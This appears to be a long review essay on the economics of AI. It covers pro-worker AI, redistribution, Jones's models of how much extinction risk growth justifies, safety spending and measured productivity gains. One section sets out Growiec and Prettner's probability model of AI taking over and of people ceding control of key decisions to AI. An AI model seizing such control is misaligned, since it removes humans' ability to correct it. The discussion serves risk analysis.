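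Joshua Gans objects that nobody can reliably tell which technologies are pro-worker. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, he argues that expertise is well paid partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads it may lower the pay of existing experts. Universal education lowered the pay of the few people who could already read and write, yet nobody calls it anti-worker. He would rather start by identifying a specific market failure, as economists did with pollution, and he sees no clear link between the proposed policies and such a failure.

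Gans is right that tools are hard to classify. The hard-hat system would harm trained mechanics, but it would open the job to people who could not afford the training, and it might make flying cheaper. An official who had to approve one tool and reject the other would be guessing about many of these effects. But some of the remedies do not require such guesses. If the tax code treated spending on wages like spending on equipment, firms would have less reason to replace workers with machines that do the job no better.

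The case for assistance also depends on people remaining better than AI at something. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI is often too unreliable to work alone, but that an assistant can be useful without being perfect. Developers are trying to remove that unreliability, and powerful AI would have little of it. Steering AI toward assisting workers is therefore most promising for the systems that come before powerful AI. Anyone convinced by this argument has a reason to question powerful AI as a goal, however fast or slowly companies pursue it.

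### Institutions that set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also put institutions first but are much less protective of existing jobs. They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive more slowly because people and organisations take time to change. The article announces STABL, a non-profit that will study these bottlenecks and how to reform the institutions behind them.

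Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. They accept Guthmann's point to Barnett that new drugs would still take years to reach patients, but they complain that the discussion usually stops there. They want to know whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and how regulators could work faster without giving up safety.

Kapoor and colleagues disagree with two groups who would slow AI down. They say that people who concentrate on limiting AI's capabilities share the industry's assumption that a sufficiently capable system will transform society by itself. People who treat today's professions and organisations as fixed may block real improvements, such as self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, or cheap legal advice from AI. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object when preserving the status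 quo becomes the purpose.

If they are right, the arguments for speed are somewhat weaker. A year's delay in developing more powerful AI would lead to fewer deaths than Barnett fears if new medicines would have spent that year waiting for trials anyway, and faster trials could save lives even with existing AI. But the same bottlenecks slow harmful uses much less than beneficial ones. A hospital needs approval before it uses a new drug, but someone who attacks its computers doesn't need approval from anyone. Kapoor and colleagues therefore have good reason to emphasise resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage when dangerous AI is already widely available. They consider it the most neglected part of managing AI risk, and see aligning the models as only one defence among several.

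### Protecting jobs or sharing the gains

Anyone who wants to hold AI back to save particular jobs should also consider the people who pay higher prices in the meantime. Suppose a rule that bans AI from some kinds of legal paperwork protects 1,000 jobs paying $60,000 a year, and a million customers each pay $100 a year more because of it. The customers lose $100 million a year so that workers can keep $60 million. The government could scrap the rule, tax the customers enough to pay every displaced worker a full salary, and still leave the customers $40 million a year better off. This calculation leaves out people who couldn't afford the service at the old price, who would also gain.

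Acemoglu and colleagues accept part of this point. They note that automation has made it cheap and easy to do things that once took considerable expertise, such as managing investments or measuring blood sugar. Workers' average pay may also rise even if labour's share of output falls, because average pay equals that share multiplied by output per worker. If the share fell from 60% to 55% while output per worker rose by 20%, average pay would rise by 10%. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation in the United States would raise average wages while labour's share declined. Many individual workers could still lose even if the average rose.

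Redistribution is therefore a better remedy than protecting jobs, provided that somebody pays the compensation. Unions have reason to doubt that anybody will. The AFL-CIO says that working families bore the cost of earlier periods of globalisation and automation. Money would also not replace the parts of work that Ruan and the popes care about, though a worker with a secure income would have more freedom to look for them elsewhere.

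A harder problem is where the money would come from if wages collapsed. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares proposals under several assumptions about AI. If AI remains a tool that people use, labour keeps a substantial share of income, so governments can keep taxing wages and retraining can still lead to jobs. If AI can do every essential task without people, computing hardware and robots become the scarce resource, and the owners' share of income rises towards 100%.

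Growiec and colleagues conclude that only policies that redistribute this capital or the income from it would then have a lasting effect on inequality. One is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in productive assets. Another is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, funded by taxes on capital and rising with capital income. Without such policies, most people would get little because ownership is so concentrated. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for complete equality to 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and above 0.9 for ownership of public shares.

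A hypothetical country has ten million adults and an output of $500 billion, of which 60% goes to wages. AI doubles output to $1 trillion but cuts the wage share to 5%, so the average wage per adult falls from $30,000 to $5,000. The government taxes either wages or capital income at 25% and divides the revenue equally.

| | Payment per adult | Total income of an average earner who owns no capital |
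|---|---|---|
| Before AI, tax on wages | $7,500 | $30,000 |
| After AI, tax on wages | $1,250 | $5,000 |
| After AI, tax on all capital income | $23,750 | $28,750 |
| After AI, same tax, but 60% of capital income goes abroad untaxed | $9,500 | $14,500 |

A basic income financed by wage taxes would fail when people needed it most. The tax on capital income would nearly restore the worker's previous income, but the country would be twice as rich. For her income to double along with the country's output, the tax rate would have to be about 58%, even if a tax that high did not discourage investment.

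*Position* proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process and companies bill for. In a fully automated economy, the tax would work only to the extent that it reached the owners of the hardware, because they would receive the income. *Position* urges governments to pass such a tax soon, while they still have a reason to care what their citizens need.

Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in supporting people through government payments. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and cooperative, but if they depend on its payments instead, it gains power over them. Universal basic capital might reduce this problem because taking away somebody's property is usually harder than cutting a yearly payment, though owners would still depend on the courts to protect their property.

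Poorer countries may have no income from AI to redistribute. Growiec and colleagues note that inequality within a country is the same whether that income goes to foreigners or to autonomous AI systems, since residents receive none of it either way. A country without AI companies or data centres could try to tax the AI services its people buy, but those people would pay at least part of the tax through higher prices. Otherwise it would have to ask richer countries for a share. Their governments would not need its workers, and its citizens could not vote in their elections.

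## How much danger is extra consumption worth?

Taxes and public ownership could spread the income from powerful AI, but they cannot make a catastrophe less likely. To decide how much risk the income would justify, economists have to weigh how much better a very rich life is than an ordinary one against how bad it is to lose an ordinary one. Charles Jones measured both on the same scale in a 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, which he published in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

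### When to switch it off

Jones imagines an AI that people can run for as long as they like. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and humanity faces a yearly extinction risk of δ. If people run it for T years, consumption rises from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). People then switch the AI off and keep the new level of consumption permanently. To keep the algebra simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk occur at the start.

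Economists call the value of a year lived at consumption c its utility, u(c), and Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. Expected welfare is then the chance of survival multiplied by utility:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Population size and the discount rate scale this figure up or down without changing the best T. Running the AI slightly longer adds g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar, but it brings a further chance δ of losing u(c). People should stop when the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens when

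v(c) = u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g ÷ δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones calculates today's figure from the usual $10 million value of a statistical life. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, each year is worth $250,000, about six times the $40,000 Jones uses for average annual consumption.

If AI brings growth (g) of 10% a year and an extinction risk (δ) of 1% a year, g ÷ δ is 10. People should therefore run it until the value of a year of life rises from six years' consumption to ten. How long that takes depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

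When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. With today's consumption set at 1, v(c) is 6 + ln c, which reaches the required 10 when ln c is 4. Consumption must therefore rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67%. Somebody with log utility would thus accept about a one-in-three risk of human extinction to become 55 times as rich.

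When γ is 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. The AI runs for 4.5 years, and the total risk is 4%. When γ is 3, it runs for 2.4 years and the risk is about 2%.

At a yearly risk of 2%, g ÷ δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so even a person with log utility should not switch the AI on. The AI is worth running only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%. Below that level, a safer AI can lead to a higher total risk because it is worth running for longer. At 0.5% a year, a person with log utility would run it for 140 years and accept a 50% chance of extinction, while a person with a γ of 2 would stop after 11 years at a total risk of 5%.

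The starting value of six matters as much as the risk, because respectable official and academic figures give opposite answers. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones uses consumption of $56,000 per person. If a year of life is still worth $250,000, the ratio is about 4.5, and switching on becomes worthwhile even at 2% a year. But HHS values a year of life at $611,000, which makes the ratio about 11, and then even a 1% risk is too high.

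Jones points out that people with different incomes should disagree as well. With a γ of 2, someone whose consumption is half the average would value a year of life at 2.5 years' consumption on this scale, and would accept the AI even at a 2% yearly risk. Someone whose consumption is twice the average would value it at 13 years' consumption and refuse at 1%. Poorer people have more to gain from growth, provided it reaches them.

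### Why a fortune cannot buy much safety

When γ is above 1, utility is *bounded*, meaning that it has a ceiling no amount of consumption can exceed. With a γ of 2 and Jones's other figures, a year of life today is worth 6 units and the ceiling is 7. Doubling consumption raises the year's value to 6.5 units, and multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9. Extra consumption can therefore add at most 1 unit to a year, while death takes away all 6, so no sum of money could make up for an immediate risk of death above one in seven. With log utility, 2.7 times today's consumption would make up for a one-in-seven risk.

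Jones illustrates this in slides from August 2025, saying that people need more years to enjoy what they already have rather than a fourth flat-screen television.

His second model uses the ceiling to find a risk cutoff. As in Bostrom's build-or-never model, the choice is between building AI for good and never building it. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The future counts for 1% less each year, after allowing for births, in addition to the loss from deaths. With a γ of 2, total welfare per person is

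7 ÷ (0.01 + m) − 1 ÷ (0.01 + m + g)

where m is the yearly death rate. The first term is the value of living at the ceiling from now on, and the second is what people lose by living below it. Without AI, this comes to 350 − 25, or 325. With 10% growth it comes to 341.7. If x is the risk of extinction, building is better when (1 − x) × 341.7 is more than 325, so the cutoff is 4.9%.

Jones also considers a *singularity*, in which consumption becomes infinite on the first day. With a γ of 2, this removes the second term, but welfare rises only to 350 and the cutoff only to 7.1%. The table gives his cutoffs for several outcomes, plus one for an outcome he does not report, in which AI halves the death rate but leaves growth at 2%.

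| What AI does | γ near 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises growth to 10% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Makes consumption infinite | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Halves the death rate only | 28% | 26% | 25% |
| Raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Makes consumption infinite and halves the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

The yearly risks of 1% and 2% in the first model are, in Jones's words, "completely made up". The cutoffs are more useful because they don't depend on an estimate of the danger, so readers can compare them with whatever risk they believe in. Anyone who accepts the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% and a γ of 2 should narrowly reject AI that only makes people richer. At Amodei's estimate of 10–25%, even infinite wealth would not justify the risk, but halving the death rate would.

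### What longer lives change

Health gains raise the cutoff so much because the ceiling does not limit them. An extra year of life is worth about as much as a year lost to extinction, so curvature hardly matters, as the middle row of the table shows. Discounted at 1% a year, a life expectancy of 100 years is worth 50 years now, and a life expectancy of 200 years is worth about 67. Fifty is 75% of 67, so people can accept a risk of up to about 25% for the longer life. Bostrom's 97% cutoff follows from the same reasoning with a far larger medical gain.

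Most of the 29% cutoff therefore comes from halving the death rate, rather than from economic growth. If safer, specialised tools could halve the death rate without powerful AI, the cutoff for building it would fall to 4.3%, because powerful AI would then add only economic growth.

The effect of caring more about the future depends on whether AI also improves health. Jones lowers the discount rate until, without AI, each year counts for only 0.55% less than the one before, including the effect of deaths. If AI brings infinite consumption but no health gain, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with a γ of 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with a γ of 3. It falls to zero as discounting disappears, because an endless future is then at stake. But at Jones's lower discount rate, the cutoff rises to about 91% if AI also halves the death rate.

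That jump comes partly from assuming that the birth rate stays the same when deaths halve. The population then grows half a percentage point faster forever, and with so little discounting, the extra people dominate the total. Jones replies that faster population growth isn't essential. If the same number of people were born each year and lived twice as long, somebody who counted them all equally would still accept a risk of up to 50%, which is very high but well below 91%.

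In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) tested how the acceptable risk depends on the value placed on a larger population. In Jones's version, the acceptable risk was about 30%. It rose to 52% if AI increased population growth from 1% to 2% a year. It fell to 36% when each addition to the population counted for less as numbers grew, and to 8% when the value of extra people fell faster. Data on incomes or safety cannot settle which way of valuing extra people is right, because the choice depends on whether one thinks it is good for more people to exist.

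### Ordinary growth and the option to pause

Jones's first model leaves out the growth that economies have without powerful AI. Houlden (2024), in an extension also titled *The AI Dilemma*, adds growth of 2% a year whenever the AI is off and spreads the risk over the years in which it runs. In the case that changes most, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. In another, people should no longer switch it on. When AI brings growth of 30%, the change is small because 2% is so much lower.

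Houlden then considers a six-month pause before using an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9% but delays the growth. In these examples, the pause is worthwhile only if utility has little curvature and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger risk reduction. At best, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%, while the losses in other cases are around 0.4%.

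For longer pauses, Houlden assumes the yearly risk falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, it falls from 1% to 0.6% after 5 years and to 0.27% after 13. The table published in 2024 suggested such pauses were seldom worthwhile, but in August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code. The pause lengths it produced were better than slightly shorter or longer ones, but not always the best overall. Under the corrected code, pausing is worthwhile in more cases. The old table is still in the article, so anyone who quotes it will understate the case for a pause. The corrected results still assume that waiting makes AI safer, and Houlden notes that a pause would need to come with investment in safety research.

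### How curved is utility?

The cutoff for growth alone is 35% with log utility and 4.9% when γ is 2. Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 10% when γ is 1.5, which harsimony cites as a typical measured value. So the economic part of the argument depends heavily on γ, which economists infer from how people save, take risks and pay for safety.

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, challenges the higher values of γ. Studies find that when income rises by 10%, the amount people will pay for safety rises by about 5% to 10%. In Jones's model, a γ of 2 implies a rise of about 22%. The studies fit a γ of only 0.3 to 0.8, which is below the value for log utility, so utility would have no ceiling. With a γ of 0.8, an AI that brought 10% growth would have infinite value in Jones's formula,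 which implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction.

This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the 4.9% figure, because the $10 million value of life comes from the same kind of evidence. But the studies compare people at current incomes, while the calculation depends on how good life would be at incomes far higher than anyone has experienced. Jones finds it unappealing that any chance of survival could justify a gamble on infinite consumption, and he prefers a γ above 1, which is common in the economic literature. His preference is reasonable, but it depends partly on which conclusions he finds acceptable, and someone could reject it without contradicting the data.

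The ceiling could also rise. Houlden mentions Philip Trammell's argument that a person with unlimited wealth today can live better than one with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago, because people have since invented medicines, foods and electronics. AI might invent many more. If its inventions immediately raised the ceiling from 7 units to 10, and the ceiling would have stayed at 7 without AI, the cutoff for infinite consumption would rise from 7.1% to 35%. For the ceiling to rise, new products would have to improve life in ways that present products cannot at any price. Some medicines do this, but most of what people buy probably does not.

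### If fast growth requires AI control

Jones treats growth and danger as separate effects of AI, but Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner connect them in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They argue that an economy cannot grow explosively while slow human managers and officials still make the important decisions, so the largest gains would require people to give up control of those decisions to AI.

In their account, catastrophe requires AI that can do all valuable work to arrive (with probability p₁) and to take over (p₂). Its goals must then either conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), or go wrong later in a way that nobody can correct (p₄). The total probability is

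p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]

If arrival and takeover were certain and the last two probabilities were 30% each, the chance of catastrophe would be 51%. A safety check at launch would address only the first of those two probabilities.

Growiec and Prettner compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with much faster growth under AI. With 30% growth, a 3% discount rate and log utility, they find that people should accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45%. With a γ of 2, the limit is about one in 100,000. They also find that people with log utility should accept certain extinction if it is at least 42 years away, and people with a γ of 2 if it is at least 379 years away. If the danger keeps growing as consumption rises, people with a γ of 2 should never build the AI.

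The one-in-100,000 limit depends on an implausibly high value of life, so it gives less support for extreme caution than it seems to. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of bare subsistence, the level at which they set the value of life at zero. Their results correspond to people today consuming about 47,000 times that level. With a γ of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. At average American consumption, that is $2.6 billion for one year of life, far more than people's behavior suggests they value it.

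The log results are easier to defend, since they imply a value of about 11 years' consumption, close to the figure based on HHS values. But accepting certain extinction in 42 years is hard to defend on any grounds. This result comes from the 3% discount rate, which makes a year of life that far away count for less than a third of a year now, and later years even less. Children alive today would die in that extinction, and there is no obvious reason their lives at 50 should count for so little.

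Even with log utility, people should give up a great deal of consumption to make AI safe. Growiec and Prettner calculate that they should give up 87.5% of it every year, forever, to avoid an immediate 10% risk of extinction. This sacrifice is much less alarming than it sounds if growth is 30% a year, because consumption then increases eightfold in about seven years. Giving up seven-eighths of it would leave people roughly seven years behind where they would otherwise have been.

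### Is extinction more than eight billion deaths?

All these calculations start from what one person would pay or accept, so, like the power plant example, they treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people disagree and accepts that this could justify lower cutoffs.

Suppose his model also counted something that extinction would destroy and AI would not improve, worth as much as all the welfare already in the model. This might be a cultural inheritance, or the value of later generations beyond what the discounted total includes. With a γ of 2, the cutoff for 10% growth falls from 4.9% to 2.5%. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff falls from 29% to 17%. So a moderate extra concern about extinction further weakens the economic case, but does not by itself rule out taking risks for large medical gains.

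People may also have reason to be more cautious about shared risks than private ones. Growiec and Prettner cite research suggesting that evolution favours this extra caution, presumably because a population can survive many separate accidents but not one that kills everybody.

### What safety is worth

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that somebody will build the AI and asks how much people should spend to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. If the danger could occur at any time in the next ten or twenty years, people could reasonably spend 5% to 10% of their income each year to eliminate it.

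Jones compares this with Covid. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the pandemic to deal with a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He does not claim that 4% was the right amount, and the pandemic was fairly short. Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and that governments could vaccinate their own citizens first. But a country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone else as well, so it may be less willing to pay.

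The full model accounts for how much risk spending can remove. In the main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would bring it down to 0.75%. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for those ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67%. He also ran ten million simulations with risks between 0% and 2% and a range of other assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

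These shares are too high for the assumptions behind them. Over ten years, 15.8% of GDP comes to about $136,000 per person. Spending that much lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mistake seems to be in the units. Jones measures spending in units of ten years' income, but when he values a life at 180 units, he means 180 years of consumption. Lives therefore count for about ten times too much in the main case.

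The result depends on the risk multiplied by the value of a life, so if a life is worth a tenth as much, the risk must be ten times as high to justify the same spending. After this correction, the 15.8% share applies to a 10% risk. The 8.3% share that Jones reports for a 0.5% risk applies to a 5% risk, the median estimate among AI researchers. At a 1% risk, people should spend nothing if safety research is as expensive as he assumes, and they should also spend nothing in most of his simulations. The argument for spending several per cent of GDP therefore requires a substantial risk or cheaper ways to reduce it.

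Smaller programmes are easier to justify. In his slides, Jones describes spending $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of GDP, as straightforward to defend. Over ten years that is about $2,900 per American, which is worth paying if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points. In January 2026 he told Gilson (2026) that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. To be worthwhile, that would need to lower the risk by about 0.09 points. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that around $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020.

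Nobody knows whether the money could achieve even those reductions. Lashkari doubts that spending on safety is separate from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect development. Gans goes further, saying that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow progress dramatically, which people are not doing because AI's economic value is too high. If he is right, the cost of safety includes lost growth as well as researchers' salaries.

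Chevalier also questions the price of $10 million a life, which comes from risks such as car accidents. She gets about $750,000 from a rough estimate that the American government spent $3 billion to lower the ten-year risk of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000. At that price, Jones's $100 billion programme would have to lower the risk from AI by about 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile.

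But low spending does not prove that people care little about extinction. Chevalier suggests they may find it hard to judge very small probabilities. She cites a 2023 survey in which 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority and only 9% thought NASA should not do it. The public may want more protection than the government pays for. The right amount of protection is even harder to judge for AI, because experts disagree about the size of the risk.

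Countries can also leave others to pay for protection. The United States and Europe pay for nearly all asteroid defence, although an impact could happen anywhere. With AI, Chevalier adds, a country that wants the economic benefits sooner might take greater risks while others pay for safety. Free-riding would make a worldwide effort too small. But a programme that met the 0.03-point threshold would be worth its cost to the United States even if no other country contributed, because the threshold is based only on American lives.

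## How large the economic gains are and could become

Jones assumes fast growth in his risk models, usually 10% a year. Researchers have measured much smaller gains so far. These are clearest in experiments on single tasks, but most firms report no effect on their productivity, and national statistics show no obvious acceleration.

### Experiments on single tasks

In late 2025, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve (*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 2026). Participants read an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

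The assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.83 among people with more. If scores follow a bell curve, the larger gain would lift an average participant above about 89% of similar people working without AI. The assistant also closed three-quarters of the gap between the two groups. In a follow-up without the assistant, people who had used it did no worse than the others, and the less educated among them did slightly better.

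Cruces and colleagues also list earlier trials. Customer-support agents using AI resolved 15% more issues per hour, and software developers using it completed 26% more tasks. But an AI adviser brought small-business owners in Kenya no average gain in revenue or profit, because owners who were already doing well gained while those who were struggling lost.

An AI tool can work as intended and still have small effects. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in early 2024. The company gave about half of 5,940 recently hired customer-service agents an AI assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Those agents identified problems 7.9% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter. Their customers gave slightly better ratings but came back with the same problem just as often.

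One reason is that agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Another is that identifying the problem takes about 36 seconds of a chat that lasts nearly eight minutes. An assistant that removed this stage would shorten the chat by less than 8%.

Software developers have some of the most capable AI tools but are becoming hard to study. In METR's first trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks and took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR (2026) then ran a larger trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, starting in August 2025. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both results are also compatible with no change.

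METR thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks AI helps most. The published experiments also lag well behind the technology. The models in all of these trials are at least a year old, and the Alibaba data are almost three years old.

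### Why the gains shrink

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers as they adopted three generations of AI tools, from tools that complete lines of code to agents that work alone. The gains shrank at each stage between writing code and publishing a product.

| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
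| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Published releases | 1.3 |

Somebody still has to decide what the software should do, review the code and launch the product, and AI has sped up those steps much less. Customer demand may also limit the gains. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but no increase in total use of new apps. Their study compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, rather than assigning tools at random, so some of the gain may come from developers adopting tools just as they became busier.

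The workforce as a whole also spends little of its time using AI. In a December 2025 survey, American employees reported using it for about 1.8 hours a week. If they produced 25% more in those hours, their output over a 40-hour week would rise by about 1.1%. The gain would be smaller if they spent some of the saved time on things that don't add to output, as *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* suggests they do.

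That survey is part of *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which also asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI's effects. About 69% of the firms used AI of some kind, but 89% reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29%. Executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and American executives expected 2.3%.

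These figures are rough because executives chose from five broad answers, and Yotzov and colleagues counted "less than 5%" as 2.5% and "more than 5%" as 7.5%. The same executives have a good record of forecasting their own sales a year ahead, which is some reason to take their expectations seriously, but predicting the effect of a new technology over three years is harder.

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August 2026, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. The survey collected 1,719 responses from 97 nations in May and June (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026, *The Customer Is the Builder*). The effect could still be growing at the companies that report one. Competition may also lead companies to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices, and those gains would not appear in profits.

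Timing could explain part of the gap between the gains on individual tasks and the gains in whole firms. Ruan cites research on a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend heavily on reorganising around a new technology and see measured gains only later. This is plausible for AI, but people could give the same explanation for a technology that never raised productivity. Comparing the executives' forecasts with actual results will be a useful test by 2029.

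### Building AI and using it

National figures do not yet show how much AI has raised productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, when AI use grew quickly. AI may still have helped, but a gain of about 0.1 percentage points a year, as the executives' answers suggest, would be too small to distinguish from ordinary changes in the economy.

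U.S. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). This means it grew by about 1.1% in the quarter itself, a pace that would add up to 4.3% over a full year. The government had revised its estimate upwards, partly because of business investment in the AI build-out.

That investment counts towards GDP whether or not anybody benefits from the AI. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on an American data centre, including $6 billion on imported equipment. Statisticians subtract imports, so the project adds $4 billion to GDP even if the data centre is never used. If customers later pay for services that run there, GDP rises again, and only this second increase reflects people using AI.

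The headline rate of 4.3% combines the two, so it does not measure the return on AI. Construction also adds to growth only while spending on it keeps rising. If companies spent the same amount on data centres every year, that spending would add nothing to growth, however heavily the centres were used. The productivity figure is therefore a better guide to the gains from AI so far, though it too includes the output of the people building data centres.

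### What revenue and GDP leave out

AI companies use far larger numbers to describe their prospects. Anthropic told investors that knowledge workers' output "represented more than $40 trillion in economic value globally in 2025". Scherer (2026), who quotes this in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn’t Nigh*, thinks the true figure is below $20 trillion. He assumes that American knowledge workers earn at most $8 trillion of the country's $12 trillion in wages and salaries. He divides that $8 trillion by America's share of the world's knowledge-intensive work, about 43%, to get $18.6 trillion.

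Scherer's method values work by the wages employers pay for it, so it may understate what the work is worth to them. But even a correct figure would cover only work that people already do. It would measure the size of the market AI companies hope to enter, but would be a poor guide to how much better off those companies would make everyone else.

An invented example shows how much an AI company's revenue can differ from the public benefit. A publisher pays a translation agency $1.5 million a year, all of which goes to the translators. It switches to an AI service that does the work equally well for $1 million and costs the AI company $600,000 to run. The publisher gains $500,000 and the AI company makes a profit of $400,000. If the translators find other work that is just as valuable, society gains $900,000. If they find none, they lose $1.5 million and society is $600,000 worse off, although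 the AI company's revenue is still $1 million.

Revenue and GDP can also understate the gains, since neither includes the $172 billion a year of extra value that Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated American chatbot users get.

Businesses get gains of this kind too. Malo and colleagues report that 32% of respondents to McKinsey's survey had skipped at least one software purchase because they could build what they needed with AI coding agents. If a firm replaces a $50,000 subscription with a tool that costs $5,000 to build and maintain, software sales fall by $50,000, but the firm has the same functions and $45,000 to spend on something else. Malo and colleagues add that nobody has measured how much spending such tools have displaced or how reliable they are.

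### Forecasts for the next decade

The lowest well-known forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.66% over ten years. TFP is output per unit of labour and capital combined. He multiplied the share of the economy that AI will affect by the average cost saving in that share. For example, if AI cut costs by 15% in tasks that make up 5% of the economy, TFP would rise by about 0.75%.

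Other economists have made much larger estimates. Yotzov and colleagues cite several, and Jones and Tonetti (2026) cite another in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a study of how automation affects growth. The last column of the table extends each forecast to ten years at the same pace.

| Forecast | Original estimate | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, United States | At most 0.66% in ten years (TFP) | 0.7% |
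| Misch and colleagues, Europe | 1.1% in five years (TFP) | 2.2% |
| Executives in *Firm Data on AI* | 1.4% in three years (sales per employee) | 4.7% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points a year (TFP) | 7% |
| Briggs and Kodnani, United States | 1.5 points a year (output per worker or hour) | 16% |

Acemoglu's estimate has held up reasonably well for the first few years. It works out at 0.07% a year, and the executives' answers imply about 0.1%. Both gains are small, though the measures differ, because sales per employee can also rise when firms buy more equipment.

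Acemoglu's estimate looks much weaker as a ceiling for the whole decade, because AI can now do far more than it could when he made it. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete alone raised developers' commits by 40%, and that adding newer agents brought the total increase to 180%. Malo and colleagues calculate that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. Both the share of tasks affected and the saving on each could therefore be much larger than Acemoglu assumed. If the executives are right about the next three years, AI will add more in eighteen months than he estimated for ten years.

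Aghion and Bunel reached their higher figure largely by questioning some of his empirical choices. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which numbers to use in the calculation, and better data could narrow it.

### A chain with weak links

The dispute over the gains from more powerful AI is about how parts of the economy depend on one another. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era but thinks its largest effects will take decades. American income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of machines from the early 1970s, but its owner's productivity has not risen in proportion.

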